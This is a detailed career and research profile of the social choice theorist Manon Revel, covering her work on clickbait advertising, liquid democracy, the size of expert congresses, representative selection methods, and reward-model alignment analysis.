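# Manon Revel: career and research from MIT to Google DeepMind

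## Education and early research, 2015 to 2019

Manon Revel is an applied mathematician who studies how groups of people make decisions and how AI systems can help or harm that process. She trained in Paris and at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she finished a doctorate in 2023, and has since worked at Harvard, Meta and Google DeepMind. She calls herself a social choice theorist on her website.

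Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences or judgements combine into a collective decision. For example, thirty households replacing the boiler in their block of flats can vote by show of hands, rank the plumbers' quotes, or give extra weight to whoever knows most about heating. The same opinions can lead to a different choice under each rule. Social choice theorists study what a rule guarantees, such as whether it treats everyone equally or how often the group will choose the better option when there is one. In the eighteenth century, Condorcet gave an early answer by showing that, under mild conditions, a majority is more likely to be right the more people vote. The result fails when the voters know too little.

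Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lottery instead of election. The block would draw five households from a hat, and they would read the quotes, question the plumbers and decide for everybody. Revel notes that ancient Athens, with some 30,000 adult citizens, had up to a thousand officials chosen by lot. She thinks her own lifetime chance of being selected in a modern country may be under 5%, and she wonders whether that should make her feel more included than an occasional vote does.

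In a liquid democracy, each person either votes or passes their vote to someone they trust, who may pass it on again. One person can therefore end up casting many votes, including some from people they have never met. The system is attractive because people who know nothing about a subject often know who does. Revel gives the example of a carbon tax, which she could not draft herself, though she knows people she would trust to do it. A main subject of her doctorate was whether this benefit outweighs the danger of concentrating votes in one person.

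### Posts since 2015

Several online profiles of Revel are out of date. Her website still lists her at Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, which she joined in September 2024, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Manon Revel* page lists her as an affiliate of that Harvard centre after a fellowship in 2023–2024. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent evidence, lists her as co-senior author with a Google DeepMind affiliation.

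| Dates | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Sep 2015 – Jun 2017 | École Centrale Paris | Student, engineering and applied mathematics |
| Jun – Aug 2017 | Nokia Bell Labs, New Jersey | Machine learning research intern |
| Sep 2017 – Jun 2019 | MIT | Master's student, Technology and Policy |
| May – Aug 2018 | Center for Strategic and International Studies, Washington | Policy research intern |
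| Jul – Aug 2019 | Aerospacelab, Belgium | Engineering consultant |
| Sep 2019 – Aug 2023 | MIT | Doctoral student, Social and Engineering Systems and Statistics |
| May – Aug 2022 | Palantir, New York | Deployment strategist intern |
| 2022 – 2023 | Harvard Kennedy School, Ash Center | Doctoral democracy fellow |
| Sep 2023 – Aug 2024 | Harvard, Berkman Klein Center | Postdoctoral fellow |
| Sep 2023 – Feb 2024 | Responsible AI Institute (remote) | Research scientist |
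| From Sep 2024 | Meta, Fundamental AI Research, New York | Postdoctoral research scientist |
| By Oct 2026 | Google DeepMind | Researcher |

She taught alongside these posts, mostly at MIT, where she lectured on probability, statistics and linear algebra from February 2021 to January 2024.

### Paris, MIT and three summers

Revel had wanted to be a journalist. According to a November 2020 MIT News profile, *Understanding how people make sense of information in the information age*, she reported for local radio as a teenager and started a newspaper at her high school. French students have to choose a field before they leave secondary school, and she chose science. At École Centrale Paris, an engineering school, she earned a bachelor's degree in engineering and a *diplôme d'ingénieur*, the equivalent of a master's, in applied mathematics. She continued to do journalism on the side.

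Revel's first research job was at Nokia Bell Labs, the telecommunications laboratory, where she spent the summer of 2017 working on the allocation of network slices. An operator can divide one physical network into several virtual ones, each with its own share of the capacity. Revel used time-series forecasts to improve this division and reduce delays.

In September 2017, less than a year after the US presidential election, Revel began MIT's master's in Technology and Policy. Her four advisers were Munther Dahleh in electrical engineering, Ali Jadbabaie in civil and environmental engineering, Dean Eckles in the business school and Adam Berinsky in political science. She compared working across their fields to speaking four languages. She had planned to leave after the master's but stayed for a doctorate.

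Her next summer jobs were closer to the subject of her thesis. In 2018, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, she studied for policymakers how regulating AI would affect people's relationship to information. In July and August 2019, after finishing her master's, she consulted for Aerospacelab, a Belgian space company, and built software that used language processing and network analysis to track how information goes viral.

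### Do clickbait ads cost a newspaper its readers' trust?

Native advertisements look like the content around them. For her master's thesis, *The Effects of Native Advertisement on the U.S. News Industry* (2019), Revel studied a very common kind, the box of links at the foot of a news article, often titled "Around the Web". Firms called content recommendation networks, the largest of which are Outbrain and Taboola, fill these boxes with ads from outside companies and "house ads", which link to the publisher's own articles. Publisher and network split the income from each ad click evenly, and Revel wanted to know what publishers were giving up in return for it. In August 2018, 36 of the top 50 news sites worldwide carried at least one such network. The online magazine *Slate* removed the boxes in 2016 over concerns about readers' trust, but by 2018 it had brought them back with a different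 supplier.

Revel began by measuring what the ad boxes contained. Muhammad Ahmad Bashir and colleagues had already collected ads from 500 publishers' sites in the week around Super Tuesday in 2016. Revel's team added ads from 39 publishers, collected between November 2018 and February 2019, a period that included the midterm elections and a government shutdown. She usually gives the size of the collection as 1.4 million headlines, but most are repeats. She calculated her percentages from the distinct headlines, of which there are 105,317 in the 2016 data and 50,785 in the 2018 data.

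Nobody can read that many headlines, so she trained a classifier. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, read a dictionary definition of clickbait and labelled about 9,000 headlines, with roughly ten opinions on each and the majority deciding. A naive Bayes model then learned which words go with which label. For a headline with words $w_1, \dots, w_k$ it computes the ratio

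$$R=\frac{P(C)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(w_i\mid C)}{P(N)\,\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(w_i\mid N)}$$

where $C$ stands for clickbait and $N$ for not clickbait. $P(C)$ is the share of clickbait among the labelled headlines, and $P(w_i\mid C)$ is how often the word turns up in clickbait. Revel called a headline clickbait if $R$ was at least 5 and not clickbait if it was below one fifth, and left the doubtful ones in between without a label. The model assumes that words occur independently of one another, which they don't, but on labelled headlines that it had not trained on it was right 92% of the time for 2016 and 95% for 2018.

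Of the ads from outside companies, 81% were clickbait in 2016 and 83% in 2018, which is the source of the "over 80%" in most accounts of the work. With house ads included, the figures are 67% and 73%. The rise between the two years is weak evidence of a trend, because the 2018 sample covered far fewer publishers and had a larger share of outside ads (68% against 57%). Politics made up 11% of outside ads in both years.

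The classifier detects style, and Revel states that it doesn't measure quality. Clickbait headlines used the word "you" 7.5 times as often as other headlines and had nearly three times the punctuation. The classifier labeled "10 Signs of Bipolar Disorder" as not clickbait.

To test whether such ads make readers think less of the newspaper, Revel and Amir Tohidi, a fellow graduate student, ran an experiment on 4,767 Americans. They took one article each from CNN, Fox News, *The Atlantic* and the *Sacramento Bee*, and made three versions of each page: without ads, with a mixture of ads, and with political ads only. Every participant read all four articles, two without ads, one with the mixture and one with only political ads. Revel and Tohidi randomized the order of the articles and which version of each a participant saw. After each article, participants rated on a five-point scale how much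 they agreed that it was trustworthy, false, credible, biased and informative.

To test the results, Revel and Tohidi shuffled the ad treatments at random many times over and counted how often chance alone gave a difference as large as the real one. Across all four publishers the ads changed the trustworthiness rating by 0.004 of a point, which is nothing. Publisher by publisher there was more to see:

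| Publisher | Participants who already knew it | Change in "trustworthy" rating with ads | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88% | +0.018 | 0.507 |
| Fox News | 88% | +0.005 | 0.856 |
| *The Atlantic* | 40% | −0.069 | 0.027 |
| *Sacramento Bee* | 22% | +0.075 | 0.009 |

The ads hurt *The Atlantic*, mainly among people who knew the magazine, but helped the *Sacramento Bee*, mainly among people who had never heard of it. Both effects were somewhat larger among participants who had passed an attention check. Revel guessed that the ads helped the *Bee* because these boxes have become standard on news sites, so they make an unfamiliar paper look more like a real one.

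The idea is good, but the experiment provides only weak evidence. The shifts are under a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Four publishers and five questions make twenty comparisons, and at the usual 5% threshold one of those should be significant by chance. Worse, the experiment used only one article per publisher, so it can't distinguish an effect on *The Atlantic* from an effect on that particular article. The article, headlined "Now your groceries see you, too", may not be neutral reading above a row of targeted ads. In the thesis, Revel called for repeating the experiment with more articles and publishers.

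She and her colleagues then ran a second experiment, with 5,040 participants and hundreds of different combinations of ad, article and publisher. They pre-registered it, recording their plan in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a result afterwards. This time there was an overall effect. Clickbait ads lowered the credibility of the articles around them, "substantially" in Revel's summary, and political ads did so to a lesser extent. MIT News reported that the loss of credibility occurred at moderately well-known outlets, those that between 25% and 50% of the audience recognised, and that CNN and Fox News lost none. That fits the earlier result for *The Atlantic*. In her later summary, Revel no longer mentions the idea that ads help an unknown paper, and says only that the first experiment suggested different effects on different publishers.

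The larger study is more reliable than the thesis experiment, and its design addresses the single-article problem. Other researchers have also found that the harm depends on circumstances. *Guilt by association*, which reports two controlled experiments on the same kind of ad box, found that the box damaged the credibility of both the article and its source when readers were more motivated to read the article.

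Revel's two experiments did not resolve the commercial question that prompted them. She warned that publishers may be trading long-term readership for short-term revenue, but participants saw the ads only once, in a survey, and gave ratings. Testing her warning would require following real readers for months to see who stops coming back. She proposed such a study in her thesis, as a trial with a publisher.

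MIT accepted the thesis in June 2019, and it was one of four finalists for the Technology and Policy programme's best-thesis award. *Native advertising and the credibility of online publishers*, the paper with both experiments, came out in 2021 on PsyArXiv, a preprint server for psychology, with Tohidi, Eckles, Berinsky and Jadbabaie as co-authors. Revel still listed it among her preprints after moving to Meta in September 2024, so it had not yet been published in a journal.

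Another of her papers, published in *Poetics* in 2021, compared the output of more than a hundred French news outlets with weekly surveys of what people remembered from the news. A 2022 paper in the *American Journal of Audiology* applied language processing to eight years of Reddit posts about tinnitus by 12,000 users. By the time of the MIT News profile, a year into her doctorate, she was also modelling a voting system in which people give their votes to better-informed acquaintances.

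## The MIT doctorate: who should decide for a group

Revel did her doctorate at MIT's Institute for Data, Systems, and Society from 2019 to 2023. She credits the MIT mathematician Elchanan Mossel, whose course she took, with introducing her to liquid democracy. In her thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (Revel, 2023), she asks what representative democracy would look like if countries chose their representatives differently. She defended it on 14 July 2023. MIT's notice of the defence lists Ali Jadbabaie as supervisor. The other committee members listed are Munther Dahleh and Adam Berinsky, who had also advised her master's, and two Harvard professors, the computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and Eric Beerbohm, who teaches government.

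The Hammer Fellowship, an award for first-year doctoral students at the institute, helped fund the work. In the summers of 2020 and 2021, Revel was a teaching assistant in probability, statistics and optimization for executives at MIT's business school. In the summer of 2022, she interned at the software company Palantir, where she built data analysis tools for utilities. She spent her final year as a Doctoral Democracy Fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School's Ash Center, working on both the philosophical and computational sides of the thesis.

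### When does it help to hand over your vote?

Suppose three people must answer a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. One of them is right with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.6, and they judge independently. If all three vote, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are, which has probability

$$0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.6+2\cdot(0.9\cdot0.6\cdot0.4)+0.1\cdot0.6\cdot0.6=0.792.$$

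If the two weaker voters delegate to the strongest, the group is right 90% of the time, so delegation helps. In a group of 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, individual mistakes largely cancel out, and the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all delegated to someone who is right 90% of the time, the group would do worse, even though that person is a better judge than any of them.

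Revel wanted to know which of these effects prevails in a large group where nobody coordinates the delegations. She worked out the theory with Daniel Halpern, Joseph Halpern, Jadbabaie, Mossel and Procaccia, and they first posted it in July 2021 as "In Defense of Liquid Democracy". Berinsky joined them for the journal version, *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy*, which adds experiments and was published in *Management Science* in 2025.

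In their model each voter $i$ has a competence $p_i$, the probability of voting correctly, drawn at random from some distribution. Two functions describe how people delegate. The probability that a voter delegates at all is $q(p_i)$, and $\varphi(p_i,p_j)$ is the weight that voter $i$ puts on voter $j$ when choosing a delegate. Voter $i$ therefore delegates to voter $j$ with probability

$$q(p_i)\,\frac{\varphi(p_i,p_j)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\varphi(p_i,p_k)}.$$

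People don't need to know each other's competence for this to work. The function $\varphi$ only describes how often people at one level choose people at another, for whatever reason. Whoever keeps their vote casts it with a weight $w_i$ equal to one for themselves plus one for every person whose vote reached them. If people delegate in a circle, the model counts all their votes as wrong. This is harsher than LiquidFeedback, the software the German Pirate Party adopted in 2010, which ignores such delegations.

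Berinsky and colleagues prove that delegation does no harm in a large electorate if two conditions hold with high probability as the number of voters $n$ grows:

$$\max_i w_i\le C(n)\ \text{ with }\ \frac{C(n)}{n}\to 0,\qquad \sum_i w_i p_i-\sum_i p_i\ \ge\ 2\alpha n\ \text{ for some fixed }\alpha>0.$$

The condition on the left limits concentration of power by requiring that the largest number of votes held by one person become a vanishing share of the total. The condition on the right requires that delegation raise the expected number of correct votes by a fixed fraction of the electorate. When no one holds more than $C(n)$ votes, the variance of the number of correct votes is at most $C(n)\,n/4$, so the typical fluctuation is small compared with $n$ and can't wipe out the gain in competence. If one person holds half the votes, a single bad judgement can wipe out that gain.

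"No harm" means that delegation lowers the chance of a correct decision by no more than an arbitrarily small amount once the electorate is large enough. Delegation can also take a large group from almost certainly wrong to almost certainly right. This happens if the average voter is right less than half the time, but the average vote after delegation is right more than half the time.

The authors then show that three kinds of delegation meet the conditions for any continuous distribution of competence.

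| Model | Who delegates | To whom | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | Everyone, with the same probability | Any more competent voter, at random | Below $n^{\delta}$ for some $\delta<1$ |
| Confidence-based | Less competent voters more often | Anyone, at random | Order of $\log n$ |
| General continuous | Everyone, with the same probability | Anyone, but more competent voters more often | Order of $\log n$ |

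The proof for upward delegation adds voters one at a time, starting with the most competent. Each newcomer either keeps their vote or joins an existing block of votes. Larger blocks are more likely to gain newcomers, because delegating to any member of a block passes the vote to the person at its head. Mathematicians call this rich-get-richer process an infinite Pólya urn, and the team had to prove a new bound on how large its biggest block can grow. If a million voters each delegate with probability one half, the most competent voter collects about 1,100 votes on average by the paper's formula, which is only about 0.1% of the electorate.

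### The case against liquid democracy

Procaccia had earlier proved a seemingly opposite result with Anson Kahng and Simon Mackenzie. They studied voters who delegate only to more competent people in their own social network, and showed that no rule relying on such local information can improve decisions in some cases without doing harm in others. Caragiannis and Micha strengthened the objection in 2019 with examples in which delegation does much worse than direct voting. In one kind of bad case, a handful of people collect a majority of the votes however large the electorate becomes. Something like this happened in the Pirate Party, where so many members delegated to a linguistics professor that his vote, according to *Der Spiegel*, "was like a decree".

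Revel answers that every decision rule has bad cases, and the useful question is how likely they are. Her team's model lets people delegate to anyone, because voters have often heard of experts they don't know personally. The results also hold on some random social networks, provided each voter's contacts are a uniformly random sample of the population. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia had also shown that a strict cap on delegations removes the danger, but somebody has to enforce a cap. In the team's model, the concentration stays low without one.

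This is a good reply to the claim that liquid democracy must fail, but it doesn't show how often it would fail in practice. In all three models, a voter's appeal depends only on competence. The general continuous model also limits how much more attractive one voter can be than another, and that limit stays the same as the electorate grows. The model therefore excludes a celebrity whom a tenth of the country would choose, which is the kind of case a critic would worry about.

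### Testing it on people who know each other

Revel ran the experiments with Daniel Halpern, Berinsky and Jadbabaie, in places such as classrooms and company workshops. On her website she counts 12 groups. The *Management Science* paper covers six, with 168 people in groups of 14 to 50. They took part between March and November 2022, after a pretest. Members of each group already knew one another, which liquid democracy relies on.

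Each task consisted of eight two-choice questions on one topic, such as identifying landmarks or predicting football results. Participants read a description of the topic and, before seeing any questions, chose either to answer them or to name a colleague who would. At the end, they answered the questions they had delegated. The researchers could then compare the result with delegation to the result if everyone had voted, using the same people and questions.

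They measured expertise with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, so that people aren't rated lower for getting harder questions. The ability estimates were close to each person's share of correct answers, with a correlation above 0.94.

Participants delegated on 505 of 1,096 occasions, and those who knew less tended to delegate more. The fitted odds of delegating were nearly two thirds lower for the strongest cluster of participants, with an average competence of 0.88, than for the weakest, at 0.43. Participants also tended to choose more competent delegates. Both tendencies were weak, with correlation coefficients of −0.17 and 0.17. When the researchers split participants into four groups by competence, the preference for better delegates was significant at the 5% level only in the lowest and highest groups.

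In 31 of 32 combinations of group and task, Berinsky and colleagues found no evidence that power became concentrated, although in one experiment a single participant received over half the votes. They also observed that controlling half the votes took roughly as many people as the square root of the number of voters, or about seven in a group of 50. Circles of delegation were rare, with only four found, each between two people.

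These patterns match the general continuous model once it also allows less competent people to delegate more often. They rule out pure upward delegation, since participants often delegated to people who knew less than they did. The authors conclude that liquid democracy was more likely overall than direct voting to find the right answer, but the main text gives no figure for the gain. Groups of 50 can't test a theorem about what happens as the electorate grows without limit. Participants also had no money at stake and no reason to vote strategically, so a quiz among colleagues is a poor guide to a contested budget vote. Revel looked at contentious questions in a separate chapter of the thesis, but only to describe how people delegated, because those questions have no correct answer.

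At Columbia University, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) got a less encouraging result. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, they tested delegation among strangers and told them who the experts were. In their first experiment, with 150 participants, people delegated more than they should have, and liquid democracy did worse than simple majority voting. In an earlier version, *Liquid Democracy. Two Experiments on Delegation in Voting*, they explain that delegation has a drawback even when voters identify the experts correctly, because it leaves the group with fewer independent sources of information, as in the example of the 101 voters. Revel's experiments are more realistic in one respect, since her participants had to find their own experts, but the Columbia result shows that even people who know who the experts are also need to know when to keep their vote.

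### How many experts should a congress have?

Revel wrote *The Optimal Size of an Epistemic Congress* (2021) with Tao Lin and Daniel Halpern, who were both at Harvard. The paper shows that even if a country could identify its best judges, the ideal number of them to make decisions would be very large.

They assume again that the question has two answers, one of them correct, and that people vote independently. They also assume that the country can rank all $n$ citizens by competence and seat the top $k$, who decide by simple majority with one vote each. Now add the next two people on the list to a congress with an odd number of members. The newcomers turn a wrong decision into a right one only if the congress was one vote short and both of them are right. They spoil a right decision only if it was winning by one vote and both are wrong. Adding them therefore helps whenever

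$$\Pr[\text{one short}]\cdot p\,p' > \Pr[\text{one ahead}]\cdot(1-p)(1-p'),$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the newcomers' competences. If both are right 75% of the time, they are nine times as likely to be right together as wrong together. They improve the congress unless it is more than nine times as likely to win by one vote as to lose by one.

If competence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best size lies between $(3-2\sqrt2)\,n$, about 17% of the population, and half of it. Revel and her co-authors conjecture that it is close to a quarter. A country of ten million would then need at least 1.7 million representatives. If competence instead runs from 0.1 to 0.9, the best size is between about 19% and 81% of the population. Malik Magdon-Ismail and Lirong Xia had already found that the best size is a fixed share of the population when small groups each choose their best member. Revel and her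 co-authors expected that picking the best people in the whole country might bring the number down, but found that it doesn't.

Real parliaments are far smaller. Using data on 240 legislatures, Revel and colleagues found that size grows roughly with the cube root of the population, which gives about 215 members for ten million people.

The theorem is surprising but matters little in practice, because it identifies the most accurate size without showing how much accuracy a smaller one would lose. In the evenly spread case, each of the best 215 people out of ten million is right more than 99.99% of the time. The chance that most of them are wrong at once is negligible, so the other 1.7 million would add almost no accuracy. The authors suggest studying which smaller sizes are nearly as accurate, and point out that representatives cost money and that a parliament also has to be legitimate and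 representative.

A single expert can even beat the whole population when average competence is at or below one half, or only slightly above it, by a margin that shrinks as the population grows. The critical margin is of the order of $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which is about 0.004 for a million people. There must also be enough people near the top of the competence scale for the best one to be almost always right. Revel suggests that competence might fall in this way because education and good information become harder to provide as a population grows. If the average stays above one half by a fixed margin, a large enough electorate will beat any single expert who is sometimes wrong.

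### What else should a representative body do?

Accuracy is only one thing to want from a parliament, and many political questions have no correct answer. In *Selecting Representative Bodies* (2023), Revel, Niclas Boehmer, Rachael Colley, Markus Brill, Piotr Faliszewski and Edith Elkind propose a common way to compare selection methods on grounds other than accuracy.

They start with a table of numbers that records how well each person could represent each other person, and read each number as the probability that one votes for the other. A selection method turns these votes into a body whose members may have different voting weights. The team then defines five axioms, or formal requirements:

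- **Proportionality:** a member's share of the voting weight is close to their expected share of the votes.
- **Diversity:** every candidate who can expect some votes gets some weight.
- **Monotonicity:** a candidate doesn't lose weight by gaining support while nobody else gains any.
- **Faithfulness:** a candidate with more support than another gets at least as much weight.
- **Effectiveness:** this measures how few members it takes to form a majority, since a body that needs large coalitions may end in deadlock.

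The paper illustrates proportionality with an invented society of five people in two parties. The largest gap between a person's share of the weight and their share of the expected votes is 0.06 under liquid democracy, 0.16 under both sortition and direct democracy, and at least 0.33 under first-past-the-post, where the winner gets all the weight. Liquid democracy has an advantage here because the benchmark is whom people would vote for, which sortition ignores by design. The paper proves no general results and leaves open which methods always satisfy which axioms. It is meant to show the trade-offs between methods, not to pick the best one.

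### Why democracy is not the same as elections

Revel made the philosophical case in *How to Open Representative Democracy to the Future?* (2023), a single-author article in a special issue of the *European Journal of Risk Regulation* on long-term risks and future generations. On her website, she lists the article as "How to Open Democratic Representation to the Future?" and describes the idea she opposes as "the mirage that democracy equals election".

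Revel divides representative democracy into stages. Someone filters the candidates, voters select among them, and the winners deliberate and then decide. If democracy means including everybody and treating them equally, elections do this mainly at the selection stage. When a party committee picks the two candidates, for example, every citizen has an equal vote, but only between those two. In her thesis, she therefore asks how all citizens could have a fair chance to become representatives instead of only choosing them.

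She compares two alternatives, sortition and proxy democracy. Under sortition, everyone has the same chance of being selected by lot, but nobody chooses who represents them. Under proxy democracy, people volunteer as representatives, and citizens nominate the volunteer they prefer and can change their choice often. Each representative's vote counts for as many people as they represent. Citizens keep a say in who represents them, but representatives have unequal power, and some may gain a great deal of it.

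Revel doesn't want to abolish elections. She thinks they become a problem when people have very little control over who is on the ballot, and she doubts that any one method suits every time and place. She suggests combining bodies chosen in different ways, so that they don't all fail in the same way. Much would still depend on matters she leaves outside the thesis, such as campaign rules and whether people in ordinary jobs could afford to serve, since a lottery for parliament would change little if most of the people picked had to decline.

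## The Berkman Klein year and the turn to AI

Revel began a fellowship at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society in September 2023, two months after defending her thesis. As a postdoctoral employee fellow, she led a research programme on AI and democracy with eight collaborators. According to the center, the programme covered AI alignment, social media regulation and decision-making by AI agents. When the fellowship ended in August 2024, she stayed on as an affiliate.

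The turn to AI was partly a continuation of Revel's earlier work, because developers of language models also have to combine individual preferences. They ask many people which of two answers is better and turn the replies into a single scoring rule. In December 2023, Revel spoke about liquid democracy and AI safety at a Berkeley event on social choice for AI.

Until February 2024, Revel was also a research scientist at the Responsible AI Institute, where she advised clients on using foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models) under a framework she had helped create. In January 2024, she and Wes Chow taught a seminar at the MIT Media Lab called Decentralized Society, Cooperation and Plurality. She also held an AI safety fellowship that year with AISST, a Harvard student group that builds a community of alignment researchers. In June she was an adjunct professor at the University of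 Notre Dame, where she created a course for the Kroc Institute for International Peace Studies. According to her website, the course covered political philosophy, mathematical theories of representation and algorithms for deliberation.

### Does a reward model learn what people prefer?

Revel's main technical project at Harvard was about reward models. To train one, developers show people a prompt with two answers and ask which they prefer. They then alter a language model to output a number instead of text, and train it to give the preferred answer the higher number. Developers use these scores to train a chatbot, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If the reward model has learned something unintended from the comparisons, such as a bias towards cheerful prose, the chatbot can learn it too.

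*SEAL* (Systematic Error Analysis for Value Alignment) proposed three ways to check what a reward model has learned. Revel wrote it with Matteo Cargnelutti and Greg Leppert of the Harvard Law School Library's Innovation Lab and Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI, with Revel and Cargnelutti contributing equally. They posted the paper in August 2024, and it appeared in the 2025 proceedings of the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.

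Their first measure, feature imprint, is how much a feature of a text, such as harmlessness, raises or lowers its score. Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer people rejected. Alignment robustness is how well the model's agreement with people holds when the wording changes slightly.

The team applied these measures to a popular public dataset from Anthropic of 160,800 pairs of conversations. In each pair, a person had chosen the conversation they found more helpful or harmless. The team compared two reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. One had learned only from three datasets of general language tasks, such as summarising, and the other had learned from the Anthropic data as well. Differences between the two give an idea of what the Anthropic data added.

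To measure feature imprint, the team had GPT-4 Turbo mark each text for 19 features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the training was supposed to teach. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive tone, which a model might learn by accident. They then fitted the regression

$$r(t_i)=\alpha_i+\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\,t_i(\tau)+\varepsilon_i,$$

where $r(t_i)$ is the score of a text in pair $i$, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 if not. The term $\alpha_i$ is the same for both texts in a pair and absorbs whatever they share, including the prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error. Subtracting the rejected text's equation from the chosen one's removes $\alpha_i$:

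$$r(t_i^{c})-r(t_i^{r})=\sum_{\tau}\beta_\tau\left[t_i^{c}(\tau)-t_i^{r}(\tau)\right]+\text{error}.$$

Only the features that differ between the two texts remain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, the imprint, is the number of points a feature adds when the others stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the model trained without the Anthropic data to 2.09 in the model trained with it, whose scale runs from about −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By this measure the training worked as intended, although eloquence still raised the score.

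### What the 26% figure means

Alignment resistance was 26%. The denominator is all 160,800 pairs, so the model preferred the rejected text in about 42,000 of them. The abstract puts it less clearly and can be read as referring only to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human choice. The model without the Anthropic data had disagreed with people on 43% of pairs. Revel and colleagues break the change down as follows:

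| Agreement with the human choice | Share of all pairs | How often GPT-4 Turbo sided with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Only the model with the Anthropic data agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Neither model agreed | 18% | 34% |
| Only the model without the Anthropic data agreed | 8% | 47% |

The last two rows add up to the 26%. In 8% of pairs, the later model was wrong where the earlier one had been right. These errors aren't due to unfamiliar text, because the later model had trained on this dataset.

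It's less clear that the reward model is at fault. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two texts as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs, so the right-hand column describes only the rest. The team also found many pairs hard to tell apart when they read them. In the pairs that neither reward model got right, GPT-4 Turbo's preference, when it had one, usually matched the reward models' choice rather than the human's. Resistance was more likely when the rejected text was eloquent or harmless, or when the chosen one was manipulative or sexually explicit. Some of the 26% therefore probably comes from careless or inconsistent human choices, which a reward model would reproduce if it matched every human choice.

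To test robustness, the team had another language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. Among pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same, agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. Of the features tested, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model would switch to disagreeing with people rose by 13% when the chosen text became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected text became more positive. The paper fairly calls the model vulnerable to subtle changes, but the effects and the sample are small.

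SEAL's most useful contribution is its method, which others can apply to any reward model whose scores and training data they can see. The 26% figure comes from one small open model of that time, with 435 million parameters, and shouldn't be taken as an error rate for reward models today. The team didn't train a chatbot with these scores, so they couldn't show how much the errors would affect its behaviour. The results also depend heavily on GPT-4 Turbo's labels, some of which changed when other language models did the labelling. Revel and her co-authors warn of circularity when one language model judges the alignment of another. They recommend that people who build such datasets label the features of each text from the start, so that they can balance the spoilers and check that the human choices are consistent.

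### Social media, academia and control over AI

Revel also worked on policy with Nathaniel Lubin, Kalie Mayberry, Dylan Moses, Luke Thorburn and Andrew West. Their review article, *Mapping the Space of Social Media Regulation* (2024), sorts existing and proposed laws into two maps, one treating a platform as architecture shaped by design choices and the other as a market governed by incentives. For example, a ban on endless scrolling would change the architecture, while breaking up a large platform would change the market. The article concentrates on the United States and the European Union. Four of the six also wrote a shorter piece for the website Tech Policy Press, *Underexplored Ways to Regulate Social Media* (2024). It followed a US Supreme Court ruling that barred governments from altering platforms' editorial choices to balance the views they carry but left other kinds of regulation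 open.

In the essay *Can We Talk?* (2024), Revel observed that people put a lot of effort into reinventing democracy for the wider public, and asked how well academics talk to one another. She argued for more dialogue among them, because solving hard problems depends on asking the right questions. The essay grew out of a talk she gave in December 2023 at a Harvard workshop on reimagining democracy.

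With lead author Aviv Ovadya and six others, she also co-wrote a 2024 paper on how democratic the control of AI is. It proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels, and its later title, *Democratic AI is Possible*, sums up its position. A scale is useful because companies can describe almost any public consultation as democratic, even if it only asks people for their opinion and doesn't let them make the decision.

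### Can a language model show a public what it thinks?

Revel's longest work from this period is a philosophical paper with Théophile Pénigaud of Yale University, which she began at Harvard and finished after joining Meta. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) ask what status an AI-written summary of public opinion should have. The paper appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026. Its preprint versions on arXiv have different titles, and the later one is *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*.

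They start with opinion polls, in which a pollster asks a small random sample to choose among fixed answers and assumes that the sample can stand in for the population. Many of the people asked have never thought about the question, so James Fishkin invented the deliberative poll. A representative sample answers a survey, learns about the issue, discusses it in small groups, then answers again. The second survey estimates what the public would think if it had the same opportunity. The organisers still write the questions and the possible answers.

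Polis, a website launched in 2014 and used in Taiwan to consult the public on rules for Uber, lets participants submit their own short statements of opinion and vote on other people's. The software puts the votes in a table, which Revel and Pénigaud call the will matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It groups people who vote alike, then looks for statements with support across the groups.

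Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, looks for similar agreement. It has to estimate missing votes because most people rate only a few notes, and it models user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$v_{un}=m+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $m$ is a constant and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes in general. The product $f_u f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint, so praise from like-minded people goes mostly into this term. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness to people of different viewpoints, and the system picks notes with a high $i_n$.

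Such rules contain a judgement about what counts as representative. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support another. A bridging rule picks the second because it has at least 30% support in both parties, while the first has only 10% among Republicans. But if the parties are the same size, the first has more support overall, 45% against 32.5%.

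Language models can work with free text directly. In Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, participants write their opinions and a language model drafts several possible consensus statements. A reward model trained on each participant's earlier rankings predicts how that person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions. Participants then rank the top four, criticise the winner and repeat the process. Generative Social Choice, which Revel's thesis committee member Ariel Procaccia helped develop, produces several statements, one for each sufficiently large group with a shared view.

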